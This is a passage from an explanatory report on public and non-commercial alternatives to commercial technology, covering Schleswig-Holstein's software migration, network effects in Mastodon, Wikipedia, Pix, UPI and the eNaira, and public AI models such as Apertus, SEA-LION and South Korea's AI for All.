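The state has therefore replaced much of its office software but has barely begun to replace Windows. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer 2026) gives the final target as 60,000 computers, so the State Chancellery's machines are well under 1% of the total. Under the state's timetable (Schleswig-Holstein 2024), the pace depends on specialist applications, which also constrained Munich.

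The email move led to about 2,000 reported incidents, or one for every 21 mailboxes, and the state set up a task force to deal with them. The replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program lacks or only partly offers several of its features, according to a document from the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the state parliament. Staff who help colleagues adapt worked more than 16,000 hours in the first eight months of 2025, equal to about fifteen full-time jobs.

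The ministry expects to save over €15 million in licence costs in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, but Jähne's experience suggests that support will use up part of the saving every year.

A study reported in ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) found that 49% of state employees rated the change to open source positively. This figure measures approval rather than adoption, because employees use the software their employer installs. A government can move thousands of employees to community software, as Munich did, and a later government can move them off it.

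Other administrations have drawn different conclusions from Munich. The French Gendarmerie, a national police force, has moved tens of thousands of computers to Linux. In Germany, a City of Karlsruhe paper strongly advised against Linux, citing Munich and the lack of Linux support from the city's main supplier of specialist programs. In 2025 Karlsruhe's council approved a Microsoft licence proposal by 39 votes to 3, despite a Green councillor's warning that Microsoft could raise prices or lock users out at will.

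### Where community software wins

Linux runs most web servers and all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Its core, the kernel, also underlies Android, the most widely used phone system. But Linux runs only a few per cent of desktop computers. The kernel is much the same in each case, so the difference in adoption must come from who uses the product and who builds the rest of it.

People who run servers are experts who mostly control them by typed commands, so a weak graphical interface hardly matters to them. Companies also pay many of the engineers who write Linux. Chip makers want it to run well on their processors, and cloud companies would otherwise have to write or buy their own system. Tan and colleagues write that what looks like a gift economy often rests on sponsorship and paid jobs. Other firms, such as Red Hat, sell tested versions with customer support.

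Most Android users are not experts, but they can use it because Google built an interface on top of the Linux kernel and phone makers install Android before selling the phone. Few desktop computers come with Linux, so most people who want it on a desktop must install it themselves.

Blender, a program for making three-dimensional images and animation, shows that a community can improve its software's interface without handing control to one large company. The company that developed Blender closed in 2002, and supporters raised €100,000 to buy the code and release it. A foundation has managed Blender since then and has produced its own short films, on which professional artists worked beside the programmers and regularly tested the software. In 2019 Blender released a redesigned interface, and the games company Epic gave it $1.2 million. Nvidia, AMD and others also contributed to a fund that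 pays full-time developers. *Flow*, an animated film made with Blender, won an Academy Award in 2025.

Blender's steady funding and professional use grew together, so its history doesn't show that the funding came first. Some studios and chip makers paid because Blender was already useful to them.

| Product | Expert users? | Firms that profit from contributing? | Who packages and supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
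| Linux on servers | Yes | Many | Red Hat and other companies |
| Android | No | Google and phone makers | Google and phone makers |
| Blender | Mostly | Chip makers and studios | The Blender Foundation |
| Linux on desktops | Some | Few | Small companies and volunteers |

Android is the most relevant example for a public service aimed at everyone, because it reached ordinary people through a company that packaged it. As a result, Google makes most of the decisions that a phone's owner notices, even though the kernel is still open. Apertus, the Swiss model, also needs a product built around it, and whoever builds that product will decide much of what users experience.

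### Copying a program and running a model

Community software has a financial advantage over a public AI service because copying a program costs almost nothing and users run it on their own computers. If each download cost a project one cent, for example, a million new users would cost it $10,000 once. If each answer from a public AI assistant cost a tenth of a cent, and a million people each asked ten questions a day, the service would cost $10,000 every day, or about $3.7 million a year. A second million users would double that.

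Terry and colleagues found that a growing audience can burden volunteers with complaints. For a free AI assistant, more users also mean a larger computing bill, which volunteer work can't cover. Running a small model on users' own computers avoids that bill, but Tan and colleagues note that such models lack the connected tools, guaranteed availability and regular updates of a hosted service.

Companies also have less reason to share the cost of a public AI assistant. Competing firms can all use the same Linux kernel, so each saves money by helping to maintain it. Paying for the computing behind a free public assistant would mostly help its users, and an AI company that paid would be subsidising a competitor.

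AI models are also maintained differently from community software. Programmers have been correcting and extending Linux since 1991, and a repair usually carries over into the next version. Nobody can correct a model's wrong answer by editing one line, because the answer depends on billions of numbers that are adjusted together during training. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Hugging Face which found that developers gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. Contributors mostly tried to improve performance and seldom did the routine repairs that keep ordinary software working.

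Feedback is harder to collect for open-weight models than for community software. LibreOffice users report faults in public, where any developer can see the reports. When several companies run the same open-weight model, each keeps the records of what its users asked and where the answers failed. The model's developers may never see those records, while a company that runs its own assistant can use them to improve the next version.

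AI may make the interface cheaper to build. Tan and colleagues report that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, can substantially speed up small open-source projects. That could ease the shortage of programmers willing to work on menus and error messages, but someone would still have to find out what ordinary users need and pay to generate the answers they receive.

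## Network effects and compulsory participation: social networks and payment systems

Even with LibreOffice on every city computer, Munich could still have trouble exchanging files with suppliers and authorities that used Microsoft Office. Any product that people use to deal with each other has this problem, because a newcomer with few users is less useful than an established rival, even if its design is better. These network effects help explain some of the weakest results for non-commercial projects, including the social network Mastodon, as well as some of the strongest. Brazil's central bank runs the country's most used electronic payment system, and India's equivalent handles almost nine in ten of the payments that India's central bank counts.

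### How a better product can lose

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, set out the standard model. A buyer values the product for itself, adds a bonus that grows with the number of people the buyer expects to use it, and subtracts the price. Their rival products differ only in size. To describe a public newcomer, the model also needs a difference in quality and a switching cost, meaning the money, time or lost data that moving to a rival costs a user:

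benefit = quality + (value of each other user × expected number of users) − price − switching cost

Suppose 1,000 people use a private messaging app, and a city launches its own. Both are free. The private app's features are worth $10 a month to each person, and the city app's are worth $14. Each fellow user adds 2 cents a month to an app's value for each person, and switching costs the equivalent of $3 a month.

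| People who have already moved | Monthly benefit of staying | Monthly benefit of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $11.00 |
| 200 | $26.00 | $15.00 |
| 475 | $20.50 | $20.50 |
| 700 | $16.00 | $25.00 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $31.00 |

Nobody wants to be the first to move to the city's app, because that person would give up $30 for $11. Yet if all 1,000 people moved, each would get $31, a dollar more than before. Moving only benefits an individual once the city's app has 475 users. After that, each new user makes moving more attractive, and the rest follow.

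Attracting the first user through better features alone would be expensive, because the city's features would have to be worth more than $33 a month, over three times as much as the private app's. Removing the switching cost lowers the threshold only from 475 to 400. Compatibility works much better, because the first person to move would get $31 in value at once if people on the city's app could message everyone on the private one.

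Expectations about how many people will use a network matter as much as how many already do. If people believe that most others will move to a new network, they will move too, and the belief comes true. A famous brand can create that belief, and so can a rule that forces large companies to take part.

The example assumes that everyone cares equally about all 1,000 users. Most people care about a few dozen contacts, so a club or a university department might move together without waiting for 475 strangers. People can also try the new app without giving up the old one. But if they keep reading and posting mainly on the old one, the new one will have little activity.

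The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think other economists have overused the idea, and argue that ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. In the example, a company that owned the newcomer could pay the first 475 people to join and recover the money later. A volunteer project has neither the money to do this nor any later profit to recover it from. A government has the money, and it can also order people to join.

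### Complementary products and customer data

The messaging app has a direct network effect because each user wants to reach the others. An indirect effect works through complementary products. *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) analysed markets in which people use compatible components together, such as computers and programs. A computer with many owners attracts more programs, which attract more owners. Munich's trouble with the suppliers of its specialist software was an indirect network effect.

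A company can also use its customers' data to improve its product, as a search engine does when it learns which results people click on. Users then benefit from each other without being in contact. This advantage is easier for a rival to match than the other two, because the rival could buy or collect similar data, and the company usually learns less from each additional record. AI companies can learn from their users' conversations in the same way.

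### Mastodon and its rivals

Mastodon opened in 2016 as a free, open-source alternative to Twitter. An organisation of the same name writes the software and runs the largest server, but anyone can run another. People with accounts on different servers can follow and answer each other, which is called federation. The organisation has been a recognised non-profit in the United States since 2024, the year the German tax office withdrew non-profit status from its German company.

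Mastodon had 244,634 active users at the end of 2021 (Mastodon, 2021). Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and by mid-November Mastodon had more than 2 million monthly users. Twitter then had 238 million daily users (Carpenter, 2022). By February 2023, daily downloads of Mastodon's apps had fallen 99% from a peak of as many as 447,000 (Fortune, 2023).

Mastodon's monthly users fell from 1.51 million to 938,000 during 2024, according to its annual report. Registered accounts rose 5% that year, to 9.1 million. The monthly figure includes people who only read, because Mastodon counts anyone who opened the site or an app in the past thirty days. TechBriefly's *Mastodon reveals major plans to simplify onboarding for new users* (2026) reports that monthly users had fallen to about 785,000 by February 2026. That is still three times as many as before Musk bought Twitter.

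The main commercial rivals are X, which was called Twitter until 2023, and Threads, which Meta launched that year. Bluesky is also a private company, though it publishes the protocol its network runs on.

| Service | Who runs it | Monthly users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | A private company | About 560 million |
| Threads | Meta | 500 million |
| Bluesky | A private company with an open protocol | 10.4 million (mobile app only) |
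| Mastodon | A non-profit and thousands of independent servers | About 785,000 |

The Threads figure comes from *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users* (Bell, 2026). The figure for X is the least certain because it comes from *X* (2026), a post on the blog disassociated, which took it from a marketing site. It fits with *Threads reaches 500 million user milestone* (Hutchinson, 2026), which describes Threads as close to X in active users. The Bluesky figure is an estimate by Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, and Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) warns readers to treat such estimates with great caution. These doubts matter little here, because Threads has more than six hundred times as many users as Mastodon.

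Bluesky and Threads show that governance alone doesn't decide which challenger succeeds. Bluesky attracted people leaving X after the American elections of November 2024, but its app's monthly users fell from 22.1 million at the end of that year to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* (Rojas, 2026) reports that registrations kept rising as use fell. Mastodon had the same pattern in 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, Threads had more than 147 million daily users. It didn't have to start from zero, because Meta had let people join with their Instagram accounts and follow the people they already followed there.

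### What happened to the people who moved

Few people who joined Mastodon left Twitter altogether. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that 2.26% of the migrants deleted their Twitter accounts. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) studied 19,919 people who advertised a Mastodon account on their Twitter profiles, and found that they preferred to keep using both. Three-quarters of them had joined Mastodon within four weeks of Musk's purchase of Twitter. The method missed anyone who had already deleted their Twitter account, but *Flocking to Mastodon* suggests that there were few such people.

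The same research measured how much of their social circle people rebuilt on Mastodon. Those who joined after the start of October 2022 averaged 15.2 connections to others in the group on Twitter and 9.2 on Mastodon. The group formed 278 communities on Twitter and 1,141 on Mastodon. The Mastodon networks were only weeks old, so some of the missing links may have appeared later.

University researchers had a better chance than most of staying on Mastodon after leaving Twitter, since they moved at the same time and kept public lists of each other's accounts. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 of them. In November 2022, 7,505 posted on Mastodon, but in October 2023 only 2,398 (32%) did. These counts leave out people who read without posting, so the true loss was probably smaller. But most of the 3,131 whose Twitter accounts the team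 could check had gone back.

The researchers who moved were well connected to one another, so in theory they could have moved as a group, like the university department in the example. Their contacts who stayed on Twitter seem to have drawn them back. The longer someone had been active on Twitter, the more likely they were to give up on Mastodon. People on servers for a particular field stayed longer than those on general servers, as did people who talked with users of many different servers.

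Journalists have a financial reason to use the platforms their readers use. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, quoted in *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026), describes two colleagues who had returned to X "sheepishly" because their businesses depended on it. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it clearly shows people choosing a product they like less for its audience.

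### The cost of choosing a server

Mastodon also has problems of its own making. For *Discovery Week 2026* (2026), its staff surveyed 102 people and held discussions with 27 in May 2026. Users found that discovering people and posts was the hardest part of using the network. A search covers only what the user's own server has a record of, so it can miss posts on other servers. Newcomers must also choose a server and privacy settings when they know least about them. Most participants were committed users, so people who had given up on Mastodon might have named other problems.

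*Mastodon is for the people* (Aubry, 2026) explains that in late 2022 Mastodon tried to spare new users from having to choose a server first by sending them straight to its own, mastodon.social. This made joining easier but worked against the aim of spreading users across many servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* found that the largest quarter of servers held 96% of the users it studied. In 2026 the organisation announced a trial in which its phone apps would recommend a nearby server in the user's language.

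A lack of money slowed work on these problems. Mastodon spent €774,000 in 2024 and ended the year with just over six full-time employees. It hired its first full-time designer in 2025. A larger budget would have paid for better search and a simpler way to join. But Bluesky also lost half its users, even though it has one main app and most newcomers don't have to choose a server, so a simpler Mastodon would probably have remained small.

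### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has benefited from network effects. Some readers who find mistakes or gaps become volunteer editors, and the better articles attract more readers. Volunteers have written the encyclopedia since it launched in January 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit funded by donations, has run it since 2003.

Wikipedia's founders had first tried an encyclopedia called Nupedia, in which experts reviewed each article in several stages. Nupedia finished about twenty articles in its first year, while Wikipedia, which let anyone edit, had about 18,000 after its first year. The quality of Nupedia's articles didn't help readers, who would almost never find what they looked up there.

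Once Wikipedia was large, the advantage of size worked against private companies. Google opened a rival called Knol in 2008, with named authors who could earn a share of advertising revenue, and closed it in 2012. Microsoft stopped selling its encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009.

Wikipedia had an easier start than Mastodon, though. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had been free online since 1999 but moved to subscriptions during 2001, which gave its readers a reason to look elsewhere. Wikipedia's readers benefited from the work of earlier editors but didn't need their friends to join. They also didn't need a new program or account, because they could find articles through a search engine and read them in the browser they already had.

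### Pix in Brazil

Payment systems have stronger network effects than encyclopedias. Neither shops nor customers have a reason to adopt a payment method that the other group doesn't use. Card companies solved this problem over decades, partly by paying banks and cardholders with the fees they charged shops.

Brazil's central bank solved the problem of attracting the first users by making large banks and payment companies take part. When it opened Pix, a system for instant transfers between bank accounts, in November 2020, it required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to offer it. Customers could choose whether to use it. Pix was in the banking app they already had, where the central bank required it to be displayed prominently, and they could use it to send money to a phone number or pay by scanning a shop's code. Almost every other account holder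 could already receive a payment, so Pix was nearly as useful to its first users as to later ones.

Pix also met a need. Before it, transfers between banks often cost ten reais or more, arrived only during banking hours, and were out of reach for many people on low incomes. Pix was free for individuals and worked at any time. Banks could charge businesses, but a 2022 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, put the average cost to shops at about 0.2% of the payment, against more than 1% for debit cards and 2% for credit cards. It also reported that two-thirds of Brazilian adults had used Pix within fifteen months, including about 50 million who had made no transfer between accounts in the year before Pix launched.

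On November 6, 2026, Brazilians made a daily record of 319.7 million payments by Pix, worth R$180.5 billion (*Pix bate recorde e supera 319 milhões de transações em um dia*, Máximo, 2026). That is about one and a half payments for every person in the country, at an average of R$565. By 2024, Pix already carried nearly half of all cashless payments.

### UPI in India

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) opened in 2016. Its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, is a not-for-profit company that banks own and the central bank regulates, so UPI is further from the state than Pix. Government policy helped UPI grow. In November 2016 the government abolished banknotes worth 86% of the currency in circulation, which left people looking for another way to pay. From 2020 the law required large businesses to accept UPI and barred banks from charging shops for it.

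| UPI | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 24.72 billion, or about 824 million a day | November 2026 |
| Growth in transactions over a year | 21% | November 2026 |
| Value | 31.13 trillion rupees | November 2026 |
| Share of all payments by number | 86.7% | First half of 2026 |
| Share of all payments by value | 9.6% | First half of 2026 |
| Average payment | 1,297 rupees | First half of 2026 |

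The November figures come from IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) and the rest from IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), which summarises a central bank report. The two shares differ because another system handles very large transfers, such as those between companies, and accounts for 68.3% of the value. The first share better reflects UPI's place in everyday life, though neither counts cash. The average payment was 1,848 rupees in 2021, so people have been using UPI for smaller and smaller purchases.

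The same operator runs an older system, IMPS, which has offered instant transfers at any hour since 2010. IMPS handled 11.59 million transactions a day in November 2026, about one for every 71 on UPI. People use it for larger sums, around 20,000 rupees at a time, so the two aren't exact substitutes. But speed and bank participation alone can't explain UPI's success, because IMPS had both. UPI also let people pay by entering a short address or scanning a printed code instead of typing account details, and let technology companies build their own apps for it.

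### The eNaira

Nigeria's central bank introduced the eNaira, a digital form of the national currency, in October 2021, with 33 banks connected by the launch. According to a 2023 working paper from the International Monetary Fund, about 860,000 people had downloaded a personal wallet after a year, equal to 0.8% of the country's active bank accounts. In an average week, 98.5% of the wallets went unused.

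Nigerians already had instant bank transfers when the eNaira launched. A company owned by the central bank and the commercial banks had offered them since 2011 and processed more than five billion transfers in 2022. The eNaira required a separate wallet that did little a banking app didn't, and in the first phase only people with bank accounts could open one, which excluded those who might have gained most. Commercial banks also had a reason not to promote it, because money that customers moved into an eNaira wallet was no longer a deposit the banks could lend.

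### Which conditions mattered

| | Were incumbents obliged to take part? | Could people use it through something they already had? | Free for individuals? | Did it meet an unserved need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix | Yes, large banks | Yes, their banking apps | Yes | Yes |
| UPI | Partly, through rules for banks and large shops | Partly, through banking and other payment apps | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia | No | Yes, a web browser | Yes | Yes |
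| eNaira | Banks connected but didn't promote it | No | Mostly | Little |
| Mastodon | No | No | Yes | Little |

Since all five cost individuals little or nothing, price can't explain why three succeeded and two didn't. Being free may still have been necessary for the payment systems, because a fee on each purchase would have sent many small buyers back to cash. It gave Mastodon no advantage, because its rivals are free too.

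The systems that won users met a need that private firms had not, and people could start using them without adopting much that was new. These two conditions always appear together in these cases, so either could be the decisive one. Easy access seems to be powerful by itself, because Threads offered little that X did not, yet grew to a similar size by letting people join with their Instagram accounts.

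Wikipedia didn't need compulsion, and the eNaira shows that connecting the banks isn't enough to attract users. Compulsion is especially useful in markets where a product is worthless until many firms support it. Brazil's rule requiring large banks to join Pix ensured that enough of them supported it before customers had to decide whether to use it. Without the rule, the largest banks would have had good reason to stay out, because a free system would take away their fees and make it easier for customers to pay people at smaller competitors. Britain's Competition Commission had feared a similar refusal when it blocked Project Kangaroo. Brazil's central bank removed that danger by making large firms open their networks to small ones.

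### What compulsion may cost

A regulator that runs its own product can also hold back a private one. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, WhatsApp began offering payments in Brazil. The central bank suspended the service within about a week, saying that it needed to assess the effect on competition. It approved transfers between individuals only in March 2021, when Pix had been open for four months. WhatsApp was already on most Brazilian phones and might have become the country's main payment app, though nobody can know whether it would have been better than Pix. Having most people pay through WhatsApp could have been convenient, but it would also have given one foreign company control of a basic service, which a competition authority would worry about.

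Brazilians' use of credit cards kept growing after Pix opened, partly because cards let people pay in instalments. Compulsory participation therefore hasn't removed private competition. It is less clear whether zero fees leave anyone with a reason to invest. Indian banks bear the cost of UPI payments to shops, and a government subsidy covers only part of it. By December 2026 a fee for shops looked likely enough that Punjabi Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, asked in a headline when it would begin.

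UPI has also left most customer contact to private companies. Two apps, Google Pay and the Walmart-controlled PhonePe, have handled more than 80% of its transactions. In 2020 UPI's operator announced that no app should have more than 30%, but it repeatedly postponed the deadline, moving it in 2024 to the end of 2026. The two companies see what their users pay for and can advertise loans and insurance to them.

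PhonePe and Google Pay are in a weaker position than Meta or X, because someone who switches from one to the other can still pay every shop and every friend. UPI's public operator sets the rules that make this possible, and it has kept that power even though almost all UPI users go through private apps. The operator's own app, BHIM, which the prime minister launched in December 2016, handled less than 1% of UPI's transactions by 2024.

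## The public AI models that exist and who uses them

India's payments operator writes the rules for UPI, but almost all users pay through private apps. Switzerland and South Korea have divided the work on public AI between government and companies in opposite ways. Switzerland built a model called Apertus with public money and lets anyone make products from it. South Korea wrote the rules for a free national assistant, AI for All, and chose companies to supply the models and run the service. Apertus has been available for more than a year, so there is some evidence about who uses it. AI for All is due to launch on December 15, 2026.

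### Apertus and its training data

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it on September 2, 2025, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one is about the size of the models that Meta and Alibaba were releasing in 2023, and *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the cost of the computing at $36 million to $100 million. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it can interpret images and audio, and is better at following instructions and using other software. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027 and has also released 16 smaller models for organisations with less hardware. The licence lets anyone use and change Apertus, including for profit.

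The Apertus team differs most from commercial developers in how it treats training data. Language models learn mainly from text that automated programs called crawlers copy from websites. A site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. If a crawler copied a newspaper's archive in 2018 and the newspaper barred AI crawlers in 2023, a developer could still train on the 2018 copy. The Apertus team instead applied newer robots.txt restrictions to older copies. Sanders and Schneier report that this removed more than 2.5 million documents, and they know of no other developer that has done the same.

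*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes further precautions the team took. The team filtered out toxic text, personal information and material whose licence didn't permit reuse. It also used a method called the Goldfish objective to make the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. Training normally corrects a model's guess at every token, or short piece of text. The Goldfish objective skips some tokens, so the model never practises a whole passage exactly as written. The team published its code and the sources of its data, which lets outsiders check what the model learned from.

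Apertus's training data contained 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages, and around 40% of it was non-English. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* cites estimates that only about 10% of the data used for other current models is non-English.

People who work with Apertus accept that these rules lower its quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted the model, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and that this affects what the model can do. Sanders and Schneier note that AI companies now pay to license some content and that the Apertus team seems unlikely to do so, which could widen the quality gap over time.

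### How far behind Apertus is

Sanders and Schneier compare the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model with others on two standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU and 78.1% on HellaSwag, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored over 92% on MMLU and Anthropic's Claude 3 scored over 95% on HellaSwag. Apertus gave about four times as many wrong answers on MMLU as GPT-5, which came out less than a month before it. Its results are closer to those of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, or of a small Google model that can run on a phone.

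Openness can't explain all of this gap. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is also fully open, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored about 8% higher than Apertus with less than half the parameters. This might be because the Apertus team discarded documents to honour refusals that others ignored, and because it spent a large part of its training on languages other than English, the only language used in the two tests. Separating the two effects would take a pair of otherwise identical models, one trained with the discarded documents and one without.

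Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at the Swiss AI company Artificialy, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. The comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests a longer gap, because ChatGPT had opened almost three years earlier. But English tests don't measure the model's main strength. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that on multilingual tests Apertus comes close to the best fully open models and equals or beats some open-weight ones.

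Sanders and Schneier try to translate the scores into people's preferences. The website LMArena shows users two models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. An analysis of its data found that when one model scores 20% higher than another on knowledge tests, people prefer its answers about 67% of the time. LMArena had no data on Apertus at the time, so Sanders and Schneier extrapolate from this result that people might prefer Apertus to GPT-5 about one time in three. But people usually choose one assistant for all their questions, and few would pick one that gives the worse answer two times out of three.

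Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but Swissinfo reports that the largest model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Damiano Binaghi, Artificialy's head of deep learning, says it is also behind them as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one.

### Who uses Apertus

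Within weeks of Apertus's launch, some users were calling it "unusable" and complaining that it got basic questions wrong. A year later it had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its community work, sees this as typical of worldwide interest in open-source AI. The total averages about 330,000 a month, roughly an eighteenth of the monthly figure that Tan and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B.

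Hugging Face's download numbers count requests for files rather than users. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than 100 derivatives, which are modified versions made by other people. Four million downloads work out at about 57,000 for each known deployment. Either most organisations that use Apertus haven't told the team, or most downloads never led to lasting use, and probably both are partly true.

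Counting deployments doesn't give the number of users either, since one may serve a small newsroom and another a whole canton. But the known deployments show what people want the model for.

| Organisation | What it does with Apertus |
|---|---|
| Canton of Ticino | Translates official documents on its own systems |
| Artificialy | Translates documents for clients |
| Bajour, a news site in Basel | Prepares local political news and searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts |
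| EPFL | Uses it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical models |
| AI Singapore | Built one version of its SEA-LION model on it |
| Current AI | Built an experimental chatbot on it |
| Liip, a digital agency in Zurich | Has tested it but doesn't use it for clients |

Most of these users have needs that an ordinary chatbot subscription doesn't meet. Ticino's migration office, which benefits most from the canton's translation service, handles personal documents in many languages and can't readily send them to an outside company. The canton could also keep them confidential by running an open-weight model from Meta or Alibaba on its own machines, so language is a stronger reason to use Apertus. Binaghi says Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, particularly between Switzerland's four national languages, and adds, "We're not doing charity." Bajour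 and AI Singapore were attracted to the model because they could find out what went into it.

Ticino chose Apertus for its officials, just as Schleswig-Holstein chose LibreOffice for its staff. A public model can therefore gain users when a few institutions adopt it, without anyone having to persuade individuals to give up ChatGPT.

The agency Liip, a more demanding customer, tested Apertus for ZüriCityGPT. This service answers residents' questions by searching for relevant documents and passing them to a language model. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads the work, found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version, followed instructions better and declined more readily when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, which is how well the sources support each part of an answer. Liip considers this the most important test because a resident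 given the wrong deadline may miss the real one.

Kruckenberg attributes some of the problems to the software around the model. In one test, the answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. A better model would have received the same outdated figure. Companies such as OpenAI build the model, search tools and interface together, while anyone who uses Apertus has to assemble the search tools and interface themselves.

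The Apertus team doesn't regard winning over the general public as its job, so nobody on the project is responsible for it. Lavrovsky describes the model as a foundation for others to adapt, and by that standard, 70 deployments in a year is a reasonable start.

### SEA-LION, ALIA and Alpha Chat

Singapore was early to build a public model, then gave up part of its independence to improve it. AI Singapore, a government-wide initiative, has been developing SEA-LION since 2023 for the languages of Southeast Asia and for uses such as public administration, health care and education. It trained the first versions from scratch, on a small scale and with data whose licences allowed reuse. For more recent versions, including most of version 4, it fine-tunes open-weight models by Google and Alibaba, which means training them further on its own material.

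Fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch and lets a small country build on a large company's work, but AI Singapore controls only the last stage of training. Google and Alibaba don't disclose everything their models learned from, so nobody in Singapore can check it, and later versions depend on what the companies choose to release. Sanders and Schneier see this as a compromise between cost and usefulness.

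AI Singapore has since built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Teo told Swissinfo that it chose the model because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data a developer used and how. AI Singapore now offers this version beside those built on commercial models, so users can accept somewhat lower quality in exchange for knowing where the training data came from. If most users prefer the Google and Alibaba versions, that will be better evidence of how much they value transparency than the number of Apertus downloads.

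The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's ALIA to specialise in the country's co-official languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician, and released it in January 2025. After what Sanders and Schneier call a rocky reception, the centre released an improved version that December, with extra training in following instructions. Without that training, a model tends to continue a piece of text rather than answer a question, so it is of little use as a chatbot. ALIA and Apertus both disappointed early users, and their developers then worked on instruction following, which suggests that publicly funded teams have underestimated the importance of this stage. Commercial developers have also had millions of conversations to learn from.

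OLMo, Ai2's family of models, is at least as open as any of these and scores higher than Apertus on the English tests. But Ai2 isn't under public control, and it relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. OLMo counts as public AI only if the term includes models from a non-profit working in the public interest.

None of these projects is mainly a product for the public, but Current AI, the non-profit with $400 million in commitments, is trying to build one. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, it is in the middle of a twelve-month effort to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. The first result is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and its contributors built in seven weeks. They chose Apertus as its model after an independent evaluation compared the available models on data origin, openness,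 governance and languages.

Alpha Chat differs visibly from commercial chatbots. It doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, lists the tools it calls on, and lets them delete all their data with one click. EPFL isn't involved in running it and doesn't hold its users' data. The announcement doesn't include the number of users, and a good measure of use would be hard to choose. A chatbot that tries not to hold people's attention will do badly on time spent, the measure on which YouTube and the BBC compete, even if it answers every question well.

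### South Korea's AI for All

On July 13, 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to build a free chatbot and a free agent, intended from the start for all of the country's roughly 52 million residents. The chatbot is supposed to answer questions, search for information and draft documents. The agent is supposed to tell people which public services they qualify for, check the conditions and apply on their behalf.

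Six groups of companies applied, and on August 28 the ministry chose three. The three are led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT, and by Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most Koreans use. The table draws on Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, and 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*.

| Lead company | Service | How people reach it | Main models |
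|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A-dot All | Telephone calls and text messages | SK Telecom's A.X K2, with models from Upstage, Motif and LG |
| Kakao | TokTok Baksa | KakaoTalk | Kakao's Kanana and LG's EXAONE models |
| KT | Ieum Cube | Television, the Daum search portal, and partners' shopping and property sites | KT's Mi:dm, with models from Upstage and Motif |

All three services will show the AI for All name beside their own. Each group also has partners that could make an agent useful, among them banks, card companies, a hospital and the educational broadcaster. Naver, which runs Korea's largest mobile platform and has its own model, stayed out. It reportedly thought the timetable too tight and the likely return too small, partly because it would have had to use other companies' models. Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms, so AI for All will compete with it as well as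 with ChatGPT.

The ministry's rules concern the models, the price and users' data. 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*, reports what officials told applicants in July:

- At least 50% of the service must run on Korean models that meet the government's test of independence, and at least 30% on Korean models from other companies. Officials were considering measuring these shares by the number of tokens each model produces.
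- Operators may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean ones can't do well, such as very difficult reasoning.
- The chatbot and the agent's essential functions must be free and unlimited. Operators may carry advertising on specialised or advanced features, or charge for them.
- The operators store users' data and are liable for leaks. They may use it to improve the service if users consent or if they first remove anything that identifies people.

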